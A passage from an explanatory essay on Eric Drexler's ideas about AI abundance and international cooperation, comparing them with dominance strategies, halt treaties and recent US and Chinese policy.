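The European proposal also favours a strong international project. An international organisation would hold most of the computing power for advanced AI in a few secure facilities, while each member state kept some means of stopping dangerous work. The author argues that limiting separate national projects would not be enough, because states with equally good AI would still race to automate their factories and could quickly switch them to making weapons.

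The proposal's argument about inspection is also awkward, because better methods may multiply the useful AI work the same chips can do by about ten each year. After three years, a data centre that inspectors had approved would then be as capable as one a thousand times larger had been at the start. Abundance could make enforcement harder too, since a country that can produce everything it needs has less reason to fear sanctions. Drexler would answer that inspectors will have better AI as well, but they would have to keep improving just as fast.

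Advocates of national dominance often accept that AI will bring abundance but conclude that power should be concentrated. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States should first secure a clear lead and then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority and offer AI's benefits to countries that stop competing with the coalition.

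Drexler's arithmetic gives them some support, since even a small share would make a rival far richer than it is today. But the commitment problem remains, because the rival would have to trust a power strong enough to take that share back.

Those who want a halt would object to Drexler's route to safety. Under one proposed treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs, track AI chips and ban research that leads towards superintelligence, but people could keep using current AI systems that are safe. Another plan, *A Narrow Path*, would prohibit superintelligence for about 20 years and ban AI systems that substantially improve other AI systems. Drexler's recursive improvement depends on such systems, as do the inspections and defences he expects it to produce.

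A halt would be safer if advanced AI is hard to control, but the economy would then grow at its usual pace, which would provide little of the incentive for peace that Drexler describes. Governments would have to keep the agreement to halt mainly because they feared the alternative.

### Little sign of adoption by governments

Drexler did not expect governments to adopt his ideas openly at first. In the *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* talk, he said the ideas were outside the range of serious policy discussion. He wanted officials to keep plans in reserve that the American military, the Chinese Communist Party and billionaires could all accept, and that would also make the rural poor well off. In 2026 he still expected the ideas to spread quietly through analysts and advisers.

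The lack of public endorsements is therefore only weak evidence that Drexler has had no influence. The same expectation also makes his influence easy to imagine and difficult to demonstrate. A government plan that combined dividing future wealth with verified, large-scale defence would be much better evidence of influence than general language about cooperation.

American policy has gone in the opposite direction. In the introduction to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The plan does include one measure that resembles Drexler's defences, the screening of synthetic DNA orders to stop people from making dangerous pathogens. But American officials had issued guidance on such screening in 2010, so the measure need not have come from him.

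China's public proposals sound closer to Drexler's. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, and the Chinese government called for helping poorer countries benefit from the technology. However, Chinese diplomats talked about "win-win cooperation" long before Drexler's 2018 talk. The proposals also include no plan for dividing future wealth between China and the United States, or for each to verify the other's defences.

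The White House accord of September 2026 is an agreement between the American government and companies, not between rival states. Its commitments are voluntary, and it gives China no way to check what the United States is building.
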